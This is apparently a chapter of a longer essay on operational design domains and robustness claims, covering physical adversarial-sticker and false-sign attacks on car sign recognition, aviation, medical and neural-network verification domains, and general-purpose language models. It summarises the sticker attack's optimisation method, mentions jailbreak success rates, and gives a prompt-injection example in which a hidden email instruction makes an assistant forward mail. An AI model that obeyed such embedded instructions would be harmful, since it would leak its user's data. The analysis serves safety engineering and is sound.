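
The taxi's stickers are modelled on a real experiment. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked two sign classifiers that they had built themselves, with full access to both. They searched for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

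The mask M confines the pattern to patches on the sign, shaped to resemble graffiti. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the pattern small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term measures how far the classifier f's output is from the attacker's target label y*, such as "Speed Limit 45". This term is an average over images xᵢ of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, and Tᵢ fits the pattern to each image.

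Because of that average, the stickers work across the conditions in which a car will encounter them. The attacker is in effect sampling from the car's operational design domain, as the manufacturer's testers do. A narrow domain may even help the attacker, because the stickers then have to work in fewer kinds of light and weather.

Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the first classifier give the attacker's chosen answer for 100% of the images taken in the laboratory and 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. Stickers aimed at the second classifier succeeded in 80% of the stationary test conditions and 87.5% of the video frames.

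The classifiers received images already cropped to the sign, but a car first has to find the sign in the whole scene, using software called a detector. Lu and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites their result as evidence that the attack did not work on the best detectors of the time. Eykholt's group then extended its method to YOLO, a widely used detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later claimed the first successful physical attack of this type on a commercial system.

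### Production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well laboratory results predict what happens to cars that people can buy, using four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the car, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Because the cars' own software is secret, they designed each attack pattern on two public detectors. They then drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. These conditions would fall well within almost any operational design domain.

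The cars recognised every untouched sign. Of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and one used the 2017 method. The overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for patterns tested on models they were not designed for.

For the 2017 method alone, one combination in ten worked. The published success rate of 84.8%, for an attacker with full access to the classifier, was a very poor guide to this result. The published rate when the pattern had to fool an unfamiliar model was much closer, at 18.9%. Each combination was also run only three times, which is too few to rule out an effective attack. By the same calculation as for the speech recogniser, three failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attack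 that works up to 63% of the time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the gap. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they passed its position, even if the researchers had removed the sign a minute earlier. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and, for simplicity, that they are independent. A pattern with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of hiding it throughout. To make a false sign appear, the attacker needs to succeed only once, so a pattern with a 10% chance at each moment has about a 65% chance overall.

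The memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted all the attacks and the car that the researchers fooled had it.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the easier attack, which is to make sign-recognition software detect a sign that isn't there. They used an image generator to produce patterns that look like logos or street art but that the software reads as a particular sign. They designed the patterns on public models, using about 27 minutes of computing for each, and tested them on two production cars from leading brands. One pattern was meant to be read as a 5 km/h speed limit and the other as a children-crossing sign.

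The researchers drove past ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon, with the pattern either in front of the car or off to the side. A passenger watched the dashboard and the central display, and the researchers counted a run as a success if the false sign appeared there. Between runs, they moved the car away and cleared its memory so that an earlier detection couldn't produce a later success. The overall success rate was 97%.

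The 6.67% and 97% come from different attacks on different cars, one hiding real signs and the other creating false ones, so they do not show that attacks improved within a year. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, a car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten trials, but their tests on real cars measured only what appeared on the display, so they do not show that either car would brake. Both studies tested sign recognition in ordinary production cars rather than a Level 3 or 4 system working inside a declared domain.

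Still, the 2017 experiment correctly predicted that an attacker with no access to a car could use a printed pattern to control what its software reports, in good light and while the car is moving. It gave almost no indication of which cars would be vulnerable or how often.

### Could the domain exclude tampered signs?

A maker could reply that the domain only needs one more requirement, that no signs have been tampered with. This would be similar to requiring visible lane markings, which a domain can already do. The stickers would then put the taxi outside its domain, and a crash at that junction would not count against the maker's claim.

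At Levels 3 and 4, however, the vehicle has to detect when it leaves its domain. It can detect rain with a rain sensor, which works even if the camera software is misreading signs. To detect a tampered sign, it would have to examine the sign, usually with the same camera and with software vulnerable to the same sort of attack. If the sign-recognition software classifies the tampered sign as an ordinary speed limit with high confidence, nothing obvious would trigger the system that monitors the domain.

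A separate detector for suspicious patterns would help against crude attacks, but Ma and colleagues argue that natural-looking patterns weaken defences that look for an adversarial patch's distinctive features. The monitor could instead treat any sign with added markings as tampered with. But Eykholt and colleagues made their attack look like graffiti because graffiti is common on real signs, so a taxi with such a monitor would keep stopping for harmless graffiti.

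The condition "no tampered signs" also doesn't exclude the attack by Ma and colleagues, which didn't touch any traffic signs. Their pattern could be on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, and the condition would still hold. The maker could widen it to "nothing that the taxi will mistake for a sign", but then any such mistake would fall outside the condition, so no test could refute the claim that the taxi reads signs correctly.

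In a Level 2 car, the driver might catch the error. When Ma and colleagues showed their images to 121 people, only 21% thought the images contained a real sign of the type in question. But the participants were looking at pictures, not driving, and a Level 3 driver may have stopped watching the road.

A more useful condition would be one the taxi can check against independent information, such as whether the signs it reads match a stored map. A hidden stop sign or a false 5 km/h limit would then cause a mismatch, and the taxi could slow down or stop safely. The taxi would also make extra stops whenever a road authority put up a new or temporary sign, and a prankster could cause them with a poster. The maker would still have to bound the attacker, by stating that the claim covers people who can reach the roadside but not those who can alter the map.

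## How do aviation, medicine and neural-network verification declare operating domains?

Aviation authorities want a list of the conditions under which a learned component of an aircraft system has to work. Medical regulators judge a device for a stated use in a stated group of patients, and researchers who prove properties of neural networks have to state which inputs a proof covers. All three fields deal with machine learning built for one task, but the conditions they state differ in how closely they match the numbers the network receives.

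### Two domains for one aircraft system

The maker of a camera system that finds the runway during landing might declare that the system works in daylight, with at least 5 km of visibility, on an approach angle near three degrees. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU, calls these conditions the system's operational domain.

The neural network inside the system needs a more detailed list of operating conditions, such as how wide the runway appears in pixels, how bright the image is and how much water is on the lens. EASA's *Concept Paper* (Issue 2, March 2024) calls this list for the learned component the operational design domain (ODD). Werner, Christensen and colleagues note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that carmakers use the same name for the list that covers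 the whole system.

The developer has to trace the component's operating parameters to the system's wherever a counterpart exists. Image brightness, for example, traces to daylight. Blur from engine vibration may have no counterpart, so the network could be outside its operating domain even when the pilot has checked every condition on the system's list.

Engineers can trace each line of ordinary aviation software to a requirement, but they can't do this for the weights of a trained network. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about a newer draft of the paper, EASA describes the two domains as a "proxy" for the missing traceability. Even if an engineer can't tell which rule produced an output, they can tell whether it arose in conditions the developer had declared.

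EASA also requires the training and test data to be complete, meaning that they cover the component's whole ODD, and representative, meaning that their distribution resembles what the component will encounter in operation. It may be hard to meet both requirements with a single data set. Suppose a developer divides the ODD of a collision-avoidance component into 100 cells, ten bands of altitude by ten bands of closing speed, and 99% of real encounters fall into 20 of them. A representative sample of 10,000 encounters then has only about 100 in the other 80 cells. If those 100 are spread at random, about 23 of the 80 cells will be empty. The developer can fill them with simulated encounters, but must then weight the results when estimating an overall failure rate, because the enlarged sample no longer matches real traffic.

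The developer has to justify how many encounters per cell are enough. Werner and colleagues note that developers still have no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use for EASA's objectives. They propose a table format for both domains and try it on a collision-avoidance system. Their ODD is more detailed than earlier ones for the same kind of system, so different teams do not yet seem to define the same domain for the same task. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), a thesis, bases a similar table format on ISO 34503, the automotive standard.

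The rules are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a further proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released the third issue of its concept paper for comment, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no person present. In a status paper for a conference in September, EASA (2026) still asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It also suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for. EASA assesses security separately from the two domains, so an aircraft maker, like a carmaker, needs a separate attacker bound.

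### A retina camera and a depression chatbot

Claims about a medical device start from its intended use, which covers what the maker says the device is for, which patients it is meant for and who should use it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers the intended use from labels, advertising and other evidence of the maker's intent, then judges whether the device is safe and effective for that use.

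IDx-DR, which FDA authorised in 2018, was the first device to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. It is intended for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, and for use with a particular model of retinal camera. Its exclusions include pregnant patients, because the disease can progress quickly during pregnancy. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the device in primary care clinics. Among 819 people with complete results, it detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (95% confidence interval about 82% to 91%) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

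Most parts of the imaginary speech recogniser's claim have a counterpart here, including a fixed system, a population, an error rate and a confidence level, but there is no attacker bound. The software monitors part of its own domain by rejecting poor-quality photographs and prompting staff to retake them. It cannot detect pregnancy from a photograph, so the clinic has to check for that.

Doctors may lawfully use a device outside its intended use. Under an FDA rule revised in 2021, the maker's knowledge that they do so is not enough by itself to extend the intended use. The maker's claim therefore stays the same even when doctors use the device more widely, much as drivers used Tesla's Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, outside its intended domain.

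Regulators have mostly kept to the same approach with generative models. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss generative AI in mental-health devices, none of which FDA had yet authorised. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults whose doctors have diagnosed major depression. FDA then asked how the risks and the necessary evidence would change if the chatbot were available without a prescription, made the diagnosis itself, treated several conditions, or were used by children. Each version would need its own evidence, even if all of them used the same underlying model.

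In January 2026, FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. American law does not treat such software as a medical device if it serves health professionals, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The revision relaxed FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. In England, under the health service's April 2025 guidance, an AI note-taker that only transcribes a consultation probably isn't a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is.

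These decisions depend mainly on what a product is for and who relies on it, rather than on everything the model could do. The retina device's intended use also limits its inputs fairly tightly, because staff photograph one organ with one camera. The chatbot's intended use limits which patients use it but hardly limits what they type. A patient with depression may ask about chest pain, and the chatbot will probably answer unless the developer has added a check.

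### A domain as a set of inputs

To prove something about a neural network, a researcher has to state exactly which numbers the network may receive. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard on formal methods, sets out how to do this. Formal methods are mathematical techniques that try to settle a question for every case at once. They end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The standard defines a domain as the "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". An engineer can list attributes such as rain or the angle of a face without knowing which numerical inputs correspond to them.

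ISO/IEC calls a domain bounded if it contains a finite number of objects, which is a different sense of "bounded" from the one in "bounded claim". By this definition, photographs of a fixed size form a bounded domain and English sentences do not. But finiteness is little practical help, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible photographs has more than 360,000 digits.

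The standard names four properties that a developer can try to establish over a domain:

- **Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input varies. For a classifier, the question may be whether one label holds for every input in the domain, or how large a domain can be before the label changes.
- **Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies. It suits networks that estimate a quantity. A developer might require that an estimated distance never changes by more than 5 m within stated limits on brightness.
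- **Relevance** ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. In one of the standard's examples, a developer checks whether a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels. Experts can disagree about which ranking is acceptable, so the standard suggests a procedure such as voting.
- **Reachability** concerns a series of decisions. It asks whether a system that the network controls can get into a given set of states, such as a collision. The developer needs a model of how the surroundings respond to each action, and if that model involves chance, the answer is a probability.

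The published note on sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes, which is backwards. The reversal is probably accidental, because the 2022 ISO/IEC draft states the relationship correctly.

A stability criterion has to hold throughout the domain, not just for the examples in a test set. This is very hard to achieve for most networks, but researchers have done it for some small ones.

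### Collision avoidance with five numbers

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It looks up precomputed scores for possible manoeuvres in a table that took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on many aircraft. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

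The networks all take the same five numbers:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Direction to the other aircraft | −π to π radians |
| Relative heading of the other aircraft | −π to π radians |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Other aircraft's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

A network scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score determines the advice given. Because the network's inputs are the attributes of the situation, each row of the table sets an exact limit on what the network receives, in terms a pilot can understand.

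*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of neural networks that advise a drone on turning. One property applies when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the drone, and both aircraft are faster than stated speeds. The paper proved that 42 of the networks never advise "no turn needed" anywhere within those limits.

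The proof is possible because each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which neurons output zero, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can check the property. But each network has 300 such neurons, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations, so verifiers try to rule out large groups at once.

One way to do this is to work with ranges rather than single values. Suppose two neurons each output x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the network's output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the ranges gets

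[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]

so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.6. It can then split the inputs into x ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5. Each half now gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5, which proves the property for every x. Reluplex uses a different search procedure, but many newer tools combine range calculations with splitting.

Halving all five of ACAS Xu's inputs produces 32 smaller boxes. Halving every input of the 224-pixel photograph would produce 2¹⁵⁰'⁵²⁸.

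The proved property covers about one forty-millionth of the volume that the five ranges enclose. The aircraft also approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so even from 1,800 ft they are less than a second apart, too late for any turn to help. The proof rules out an absurd answer in an extreme situation, but doesn't show that the system prevents collisions. Showing that requires reachability analysis with a model of how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues also checked properties over much larger boxes, and in one case found a violating input that random sampling could easily miss.

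Verification tools have since improved a great deal. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2025, can settle most of the standard ACAS Xu questions in seconds. It can also handle image networks with millions of parameters, though usually only for small changes to one image. ISO/IEC describes the self-attention layers of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as especially hard to verify. A proof may also not hold for the deployed software. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs that caused errors in supposedly verified networks, because the verifier had not accounted exactly for how computers round numbers.

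An aircraft maker can also limit how much depends on the networks. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called Safety Net, which is meant to save memory while keeping the compressed data correct.

### Light rain has no list of pixel values

The imaginary motorway feature's domain allowed up to 2.5 mm of rain per hour. To prove that its camera network detects every lorry in such rain, a verifier would need the set of all images that a camera could record in those conditions, and nobody knows how to write that set down. The same rainfall can produce a few drops on the lens, spray from a lorry, or headlights reflected on a wet road, and each looks different with another camera or at another time of day. A single pixel's value doesn't indicate how much rain is falling. ISO/IEC also distinguishes inputs that mean something individually, as in its example of collision avoidance, from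 inputs that don't, and notes that meaningful values are harder to define for the second kind.

Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, which concerns the neighbourhood of one sampled image. They might take a photograph that the network correctly classifies as a lorry, let every pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and prove that the answer stays "lorry" for every image they could produce this way. In symbols, for a photograph x and a limit r:

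f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r at every pixel value i

This neighbourhood only partly overlaps the declared domain. It contains vast numbers of faint speckle patterns that no weather would produce. A photograph of the same lorry a minute later, in light rain, can lie far outside it, because a raindrop on the lens can change a pixel by 100 steps. The certificate for the dry photograph therefore doesn't cover the rainy one, even though both are inside the operational design domain.

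Certificates combined with sampling can still support a bounded claim. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 photographs independently from the declared domain, D, and a verifier certifies every one. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that the network is vulnerable within the stated limit on fewer than 0.1% of the photographs in D. Each proof covers every attack within the limit on one photograph, and the sample supports an estimate for D. This is much stronger evidence than 3,000 failed attacks, since a better attacker can't overturn a proof. But it still depends on the sample representing D, and it covers only changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, which excludes a sticker that changes fewer pixels by much more.

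Some certificates cover more meaningful changes to the input. ISO/IEC gives the example of proving that a network still classifies a car as a "car" when the image rotates by up to 5 degrees. This proof is much more feasible because rotation has one parameter and a known formula for its effect on the pixels, while no equally exact formula exists for rain.

### Describing the domain through data

If nobody can write down the set of images, a developer can try to describe it with examples. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, contrast this approach with carmakers' use of scenarios. They set out the dimensions along which a developer should define an ODD's parameters, and categorize the data a component may encounter in operation. Their example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the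 combinations of speed, altitude and other quantities at which it can fly safely.

Separate minimum and maximum values for speed and altitude would describe that envelope badly, because the range of safe speeds changes with altitude. A developer can record how the parameters depend on each other and check whether the data include points near the boundary, especially where several parameters approach their limits together. Werner and colleagues want an ODD to contain distributions as well as ranges. These additions make gaps in the data easier to find, but for a camera they do not define a set of images that a verifier could search. Two photographs can have the same recorded rainfall, brightness and speed and differ in nearly every pixel.

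Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway by camera. They used simulated photographs to train a second network, which takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two further numbers for variation, and produces a small image of the view. Connecting the two networks gave them a single network with four inputs, so a verifier can search ranges of position and heading much as it does for ACAS Xu. The researchers proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre.

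The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw a shadow across the runway, the proof doesn't cover one, even if the written domain includes sunny afternoons. The researchers therefore estimated, again from samples, how well the generator reproduced the range of plausible images. Their method still extends the proof from neighbourhoods of individual images to a continuous range of situations, and a tester can measure the remaining uncertainty.

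### York's argument from context to data

A safety case for a neural network that processes camera images has to connect the written domain to the data, even if no one can prove the connection. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) set out a structure for such an argument in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). The argument's main claim is that the learned component satisfies its assigned safety requirements in a defined environment. The developer has to describe that environment and the system around the component before making the argument.

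The argument then proceeds in stages. In the guidance's running example, a self-driving car approaches a crossing, and its detector must identify pedestrians when the car is 50 m away. The developer turns this into measurable requirements, such as how many pedestrians the network may miss and how accurately it must locate them. Robustness requirements specify the variations, such as in light and posture, over which that performance must hold.

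The next step is to set requirements for the data, which have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If the declared environment includes dusk, the developer has to collect images at dusk and explain why they are sufficient. The developer then trains the network, verifies it on data kept separate from training, and checks that it still meets the requirements inside the complete system. Each stage has its own argument and evidence, so a reviewer who accepts the test results can still reject the claim that the data cover the environment.

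AMLAS doesn't supply the missing set of images. A developer may have only expert judgement and a coverage measure to defend the choice of dusk images, and the reviewer has to decide whether they are enough. The argument covers attackers only if the safety or robustness requirements include them. During operation, the developer has to monitor whether the assumptions about the environment still hold. If the operator moves the car to a city where it snows, the old test results remain valid for the old environment, but the developer has to revisit the requirements, data and tests for the new one.

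## Why does a general-purpose model lack an operational design domain?

York's guidance on learned components starts from a defined environment, such as a crossing with a car 50 m away, whereas the developer of a general-purpose language model starts from a huge collection of text and trains the model to fill in missing words. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, treat the lack of any more specific task as the most important feature of such models. Developers then train the models to chat, write code and refuse harmful requests, but they can still do a wide range of jobs afterward. Other companies adapt them to purposes that the original developer may know nothing about.

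This is a problem for anyone who wants to claim that the model as a whole is robust. The argument has four steps:

1. An overall robustness claim has to state a function and the conditions under which the system performs it.
2. Developers release general-purpose models with neither.
3. Nobody can list the uses of such a model in advance.
4. Therefore nobody can test an overall robustness claim about it.

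In the notation used for the speech recogniser, the function determines φ, the property that must hold, and the conditions make up D. A tester needs D to decide which inputs to draw and φ to decide which outputs to count as failures.

### Nobody certifies a generic vehicle

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf wrote that most audits of algorithms ignored a system's operational envelope, the limits within which its makers intend it to work. She argued that general models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion lacked an envelope, which had made evaluating their risk and safety "intractable due to the sheer number of applications".

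Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation. An authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no authority has a standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle across all domains. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task before doing anything else. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use and proposes categories for describing an AI system's operating domain.

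Each use of a model needs a separate assessment because safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability of a hazard and the severity of the harm. Suppose a model sometimes gives a wrong number without indicating any uncertainty. The error hardly matters in a bedtime story, but it could kill a patient if the number is the rate for an intravenous drip. The probability of an error may also differ, since a story contains few numbers and a dosing tool produces one every time. A single risk rating for the model would have to average over both uses.

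The phrase "sheer number" is less convincing. Suppose a developer had a list of 500 uses and wanted to show a failure rate below 0.1% in each, with 95% confidence in all 500 results together. Splitting the 5% allowance for error evenly leaves 0.01% per use, so each use needs

n ≈ −ln(0.0001) / 0.001 ≈ 9,200

clean trials, or about 4.6 million in total. A large developer could probably run that many automated trials. The harder part is deciding, for each use, what counts as a failure and how often each kind of input occurs, which takes somebody who knows the job. A lawyer has to explain what makes a contract summary misleading, and a nurse has to do the same for a handover note. And however well the developer does this, the 4.6 million trials provide no information about use number 501.

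### Level 5 cars still have one job

Some outcomes are unacceptable whatever a model is for. A claim that a model will not provide a working method for making a nerve agent, for example, does not require a list of the model's functions. Such claims are an exception to the premise that a robustness claim needs a stated function, but they cover only a small part of what people usually mean by robustness. They do not cover a contract summary that is wrong because the scanned page was crooked.

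For everything else, the model's lack of a defined function is a bigger problem than its lack of a defined domain. A Level 5 car has an unlimited domain, but its function is still driving. A tester could therefore sample the roads and weather in which people drive, count the car's crashes per million kilometres and compare that rate with human drivers' rate. The sampling would be difficult and expensive, but people would know roughly what the result meant.

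Driving failures can be counted per kilometre, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent unit. A rate of failures per million words would count wrong drug doses and clumsy rhymes together. The model also has no single human baseline, because it should be compared with a nurse for one use and a children's author for another.

Following the user's instructions is a poor φ for a robustness claim, though a developer might call it the model's function, because a jailbroken model that explains how to make a nerve agent has followed its user's instructions. Khlaaf complains more generally that AI researchers treat a system as safe because it does what people intended. Safety engineers also ask what harm a system can do while it meets its specification.

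Even if the developer added a requirement that the model refuse harmful requests, a tester would need to know which product the model is in to mark an answer right or wrong, because what is harmful depends on the setting. A tool for hospital pharmacists may need to give the lethal dose of a drug, while a chatbot for teenagers probably should not.

### Usage policies as a partial domain

Developers do publish usage policies, which resemble a domain in that they state some limits on how a model may be used. A policy typically bans certain uses, such as fraud or weapons development, and may attach conditions to others, for example by requiring a qualified person to review medical advice.

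But a usage policy mainly lists exclusions, as does comma.ai's description of its driving feature, which did not exclude hiking trails. A user who asks a chat assistant whether a photographed mushroom is edible probably breaks no rule, even if the developer never tested the model on mushrooms. The policy also governs what users do, and the model often has no way to detect whether they are complying, for example when the policy requires a doctor to review the answer.

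Treating the policy as the domain would also exclude jailbreaks from a robustness claim that is supposed to cover them. A user who jailbreaks a model to get a weapons recipe is violating the policy, so the attack would fall outside the domain and could not count against the developer's claim. The taxi maker who excluded tampered signs could dismiss attacks in the same way.

Prompt injection can occur even when the user follows the policy. For example, any normal policy allows an office worker to ask an assistant to summarise her unread email, but one message might contain hidden instructions to forward the others to a stranger. This is an in-domain attack, because the task is ordinary and the policy does not limit what the sender can write.

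### Use number 501

Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue that many eventual uses of a general-purpose model are hard or even impossible for its developer to foresee. They mention hiring, lending, children's stories, legal drafting and programming, each with its own risks. The law has dealt with general-purpose products before, and it does not usually hold a telephone maker liable for crimes people arrange by phone.

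They also explain what evaluators lose when a model has no defined task. If a tool predicts whether borrowers will repay, the evaluator can check who repaid. The tool accepts a known set of inputs, so the evaluator knows the scope of the test. A second evaluator with the same data and measures should get the same result. Evaluators of general-purpose models instead choose broad abilities, such as reasoning, and often measure them with multiple-choice questions that look little like real work. The results can also change greatly with the wording of the prompt or with further training, so a model's score may not predict how a product built on it performs.

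A company that builds a product on the model is better placed than the model's developer to declare an operational design domain. For example, a hospital that wants a tool for drafting discharge letters knows its wards, forms and staff. It can state that doctors will use the tool in English, for adult patients, and will read each letter before it goes out. The model's developer could not have declared that function or those conditions. The hospital still has to show that the product keeps the model to that job, and it needs a separate attacker bound.

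A developer with a popular chat service may be unable to list its uses in advance, but it can take a random sample of last month's conversations. The sample would reflect how often each use actually occurred, so it could stand in for D, and the developer could estimate how often the model broke some stated rule. The resulting claim would be bounded, but it would cover only that month.

A measured failure rate could quickly become wrong. Suppose the rate is 0.1%, and the next month 2% of conversations involve a new use in which the model fails half the time. The new use alone brings the overall rate to at least 1%, ten times the measured figure. The developer also sees no logs from people who download a freely available model and run it on their own computers.

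Under this argument, the claim "this model is robust" can't be tested, but narrower claims may still be testable, such as claims about a hospital's letter-writing tool, last month's conversations or one forbidden output. Khlaaf's recommendation to assess each intended use depends on this distinction, because those assessments would be impossible if they required an overall domain.

### Upstream and downstream safety

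*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety assessment. "Downstream" safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system where people will use it. "Upstream" safety concerns the model itself, regardless of any particular product, for example whether it can explain how to make bombs or evade human control.

They use a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone starts work on it. A safety engineer would therefore write different requirements for the same robot in each setting.

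The car industry can assess a part before knowing which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context". The supplier designs the part around assumptions about the vehicle, and the carmaker later checks whether those assumptions hold. This approach might seem ideal for a general-purpose model. The developer could assume, for instance, that a professional checks every output, and leave a hospital that uses the model to make sure this happens.

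McDermid and colleagues doubt that this works well even for much simpler parts. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with either one motor or two. The effect of a fault depends on the layout. A motor that suddenly brakes one wheel could pull the car to the side, whereas one on the axle slows both rear wheels. In their experience, analysing all the possible layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design. The analysis will be much harder for a general-purpose model, which has no finished list of uses.

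Aviation authorities certify engines separately from the aircraft that carry them, which is a more encouraging precedent and complicates Khlaaf's comparison. But an engine certificate comes with operating limits and all engines have the same basic function, whereas a general-purpose model has neither operating limits nor a single basic function.

The missing setting also makes upstream test results hard to interpret. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million operations or hours, while tests of language models had found jailbreaks succeeding in tens of percent of attempts. They point out that whether this is as terrible as it looks depends on the context of use. A jailbreak rate counts successes per attempt, so comparing it with an hourly target requires knowing the number of attempts per hour.

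Suppose an attempt succeeds 20% of the time and every success is dangerous. If a ship's voyage-planning tool, open only to its officers, faces one attempt in 200,000 hours, the rate of dangerous failures is

0.2 × (1 / 200,000) = 1 in 1,000,000 hours

If 20% of attacks succeed, a public chatbot that is attacked once a minute would have 12 dangerous failures an hour. Nobody can estimate the number of attacks well, because attackers try more often when they stand to gain more. But without some estimate, the 20% rate cannot be compared with the target.

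General findings about how models fail can still help engineers assess a specific product. For example, models often fail when their inputs differ from the training data. McDermid and colleagues suggest turning such weaknesses into questions about each product. For a self-driving car trained in Germany and used in France, an engineer would ask which French road signs look different, which look the same but have another meaning, and whether differences in size change the distance at which the car can read them.

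### Why developers test the model itself

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly work upstream. McDermid and colleagues examined the safety frameworks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by the start of 2025. DeepMind set "critical capability levels", thresholds beyond which a model may pose a higher risk unless the developer adds protections. These levels covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's categories were similar but also included persuasion. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

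Their main reason is that a model keeps its dangerous capabilities wherever it is deployed. If a model can automate an attack on a power grid, a hospital's promise to use it only for discharge letters does not restrict other customers. Nor would any customer's restrictions apply to someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. DeepMind's framework therefore includes measures against theft as well as limits on deployment. Testing for a capability early also gives researchers time to develop protections before the risk materialises.

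Habli, Hawkins and colleagues argue in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that a general-purpose model does not produce harm on its own. In DeepMind's example of a model that helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat, the harm also requires a person who wants to cause it and has the necessary resources. A description of the capability therefore includes assumptions about society, and Habli and colleagues want developers to separate those assumptions from the technical claim about the model.

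The reply is correct but incomplete, because for this kind of harm the relevant context hardly changes between products. A developer that sells access to millions of people can assume that a few of them are malicious, without knowing whether they will use a chat window or a programming tool. This makes upstream assessment much more reasonable for biological weapons than for misleading contract summaries, where nearly everything depends on the product.

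Wang, Selbst and colleagues propose a similar division for regulators. Regulators would normally address uses and consequences, because rules for the model itself tend to rely on measures such as the amount of computing used in training, which are poor indicators of most harms. Rules for the model would be a last resort, allowed only if regulating the use is impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

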